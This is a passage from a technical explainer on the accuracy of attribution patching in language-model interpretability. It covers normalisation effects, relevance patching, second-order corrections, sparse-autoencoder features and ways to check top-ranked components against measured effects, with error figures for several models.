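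The gradient predicts only half of this. Making the first number slightly smaller shrinks the whole stream, but the division undoes that and the result is still (1, 0), so the slope for the first number is zero. Raising the second number by 1 raises its normalised value by about 1/5, so the slope for the second number is −1/5. The predicted effect is (0 − 5) × 0 + (5 − 0) × (−1/5) = −1. This estimate includes the effect of adding the new stream's information but misses the effect of removing the old stream's.

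This happens even if the normalisation is the last step before the output. Nanda was surprised that estimates for the residual stream weren't nearly perfect close to the final layer, where almost everything except the normalisation is linear. But the output of a single head is usually a small part of the stream and nearly at right angles to it, so replacing it hardly changes the stream's length, and the normalisation is close to linear.

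As a simple remedy, Nanda suggests treating the divisor as a constant in the backward pass. With the divisor fixed at 5, the slopes are 1/5 and −1/5. The predicted effect is then −1 − 1 = −2, which exactly matches the measured effect because both streams have length 5. Streams from two similar prompts often have similar lengths, but if they don't, fixing the divisor introduces its own error.

Relevance patching (RelP), proposed by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, includes this remedy along with other changes to the backward pass, all taken from layer-wise relevance propagation. It treats attention weights as constants. In MLP layers, it replaces the slope of each neuron's function with the ratio of the function's output to its input, which is the epsilon rule discussed earlier. Where a network multiplies two signals, RelP passes back half of the usual gradient. It still multiplies a difference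 in hidden values by a gradient, though a modified one, and takes two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP also did better across the other models, which included versions of Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 with up to 7 billion parameters. The largest gains were for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

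RelP treats attention weights as constants, so no gradient flows through them to queries and keys, and RelP leaves out any effect a component has by changing where later heads attend. This may not matter much in many cases. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, replacing a whole hidden state still had 90% of its effect with the attention weights held fixed. But RelP can't replace Kramár and colleagues' attention correction for studying queries and keys. The tests of RelP against measured effects also cover only IOI prompts built from three sentence templates, and they use correlation, which doesn't test the size of the estimates.

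### Second-order corrections

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which here covers all pairs of a component's values.

The curvature used for the correction has to come from the whole network. The curvature of a neuron's own function was almost unrelated to the curvature of the activation with respect to that neuron (r = 0.04). Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

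Their second version splits the replacement into several equal steps and recomputes the gradient and the second-order term at each step. The table shows part of their results for attention heads and other components. The error is an average over the five components with the largest measured effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of the measured effects. In the greater-than task, the model has to complete a span of years with a later year, and in the factual task it has to recall a fact.

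| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | not run |
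| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

Attribution patching had errors of 7% to 69% across all 14 combinations of model and task. The corrections work well on most IOI prompts, but a single step can overshoot when the replacement is large, as in Pythia-410M. The corrections hardly help on factual recall.

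Some of the remaining error probably doesn't come from curvature. Integrated gradients here average the slope as only one head changes from its old value to its new one, so with enough steps they should equal the measured effect, as in the exact formula for a single pixel. But the error for Gemma-2-2B is still 40.6% after ten steps, almost the same as for the five-step correction. For Pythia-410M, it was no lower with 35 steps than with ten. Either the activation changes very abruptly along the way, or the estimates and measurements are for slightly different replacements. In the second case, the errors for attribution patching in the first column are also too high.

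The amount of computation is a bigger problem for this method because, as with pixels, computing the second-order term for one component takes more work than measuring its effect exactly. Zhang and Wang report that the one-step correction takes 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more, compared with about 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients.

In the earlier attention example, the second-order term raises the predicted change in the weight from 0.008 to 0.040, still far below the actual 0.748.

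A variant of integrated gradients that needs less computation averages the gradients over several inputs between the two prompts, so one set of passes covers all components. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes each gradient at the middle of its step instead of the end, which makes the numerical error shrink with the square of the number of steps without extra computation. But moving between the inputs changes all hidden values together, which can make the result inaccurate for single components, as it was for single pixels.

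### Learned features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for directions in the hidden values that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's hidden values as a sum of a few such directions, called features. Each feature has a strength f and a direction d. Removing a feature subtracts f × d from the hidden values, so the estimate is

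predicted drop = f × sum of dⱼ × ∂a/∂hⱼ

One backward pass gives the gradient for all features, and each feature's estimate then takes only one sum. An autoencoder can have many more features than the layer has neurons, but most have a strength of zero at any one token, and removing those changes nothing. Only the active features need measuring, so the estimate saves less work than the total number of features suggests. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features at a token where the layer has 500 neurons. Measuring the active features one by one is then 20 to 50 times less work than measuring the neurons.

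Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to choose features in Pythia-70M for subject–verb agreement, such as matching "is" or "are" to the subject of a sentence. The chosen features accounted for the model's behaviour about as well as features chosen with integrated gradients, which need many more passes. This comparison evaluates the features as a set and doesn't check each feature's estimate against its measured drop. Replacing features with their values on another prompt can also add error, because the autoencoder's own ReLU is a further source of curvature, as Zhang and Wang note.

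### Measuring the top candidates

Nanda recommends using attribution patching to generate hypotheses and then checking them by other means. The usual procedure is to estimate every component's effect, sort the components by estimate, and measure the effects of those at the top. One forward pass is enough to rule out a component whose estimate was too high. But a component whose estimate is close to zero never gets measured, even if its effect is large. Saturated attention and cancellation both cause such underestimates.

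Zhang and Wang give an example from GPT-2 on IOI prompts. The head L4H11, which detects repeated names, has the seventh-largest measured effect, but attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. Someone who measured only the 20 heads with the largest estimates would miss it. The second-order correction moves it up to 12th.

To flag such cases, they divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the estimate and treat any ratio above 0.3 as suspect. The ratio for L4H11 is 1.32. In Pythia-410M, the 0.3 threshold flagged 40% of the components. It caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Computing the ratio requires the second-order term, so it takes as much computation as the one-step correction and more than measuring the component. It saves time only compared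 with the correction that uses several steps.

Kramár and colleagues instead limit how large an effect the screening could have missed. They replace random subsets of the unmeasured components and compare the average effect of the subsets that include a given component with the average of those that don't. Each run gives information about all the components at once. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effect of any remaining component, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%. More runs make the limit tighter. The method assumes that effects roughly add up. If they don't, the comparison is off by the component's total interaction with the others, multiplied by the fraction of components in each subset. Smaller subsets reduce this error but need more runs.

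Exact measurements of some components can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the errors for many neurons have the same sign. They measured a small sample of neurons with estimates ranging from small to large, took the median error and added it to every unmeasured estimate. They used the rest of their 256 measurements per layer on the neurons with the largest estimates.

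For Gemma-2-9B, with up to 14,336 neurons in a layer, the average error with the shift was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time went only to the largest estimates. The total error was 0.7% to 1.2% of the total effect. On IOI prompts, getting below 1% without the shift took 2,416 measurements and about eight times as long. On subject–verb agreement, 32 measurements were enough and the shift wasted time. The reduction in average error was similar for Qwen3-32B, at 14% to 18%. Both procedures found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the shift makes the estimates more accurate but hardly changes which neurons a researcher would pick out.

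The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled for IOI and subject–verb agreement in Gemma-2-9B.

Errors also recur from one prompt to the next. For attention heads in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues measured effects on a set of factual prompts, averaged each head's error and added this average to its estimates on new prompts. This reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79% without any measurements on the new prompts. Where the correction helps, they project that it saves more computation than the initial measurements took after 500 to 2,700 prompts. On IOI prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction made the error 52% larger, probably because they had measured each head mostly on prompts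 where its estimate was large.
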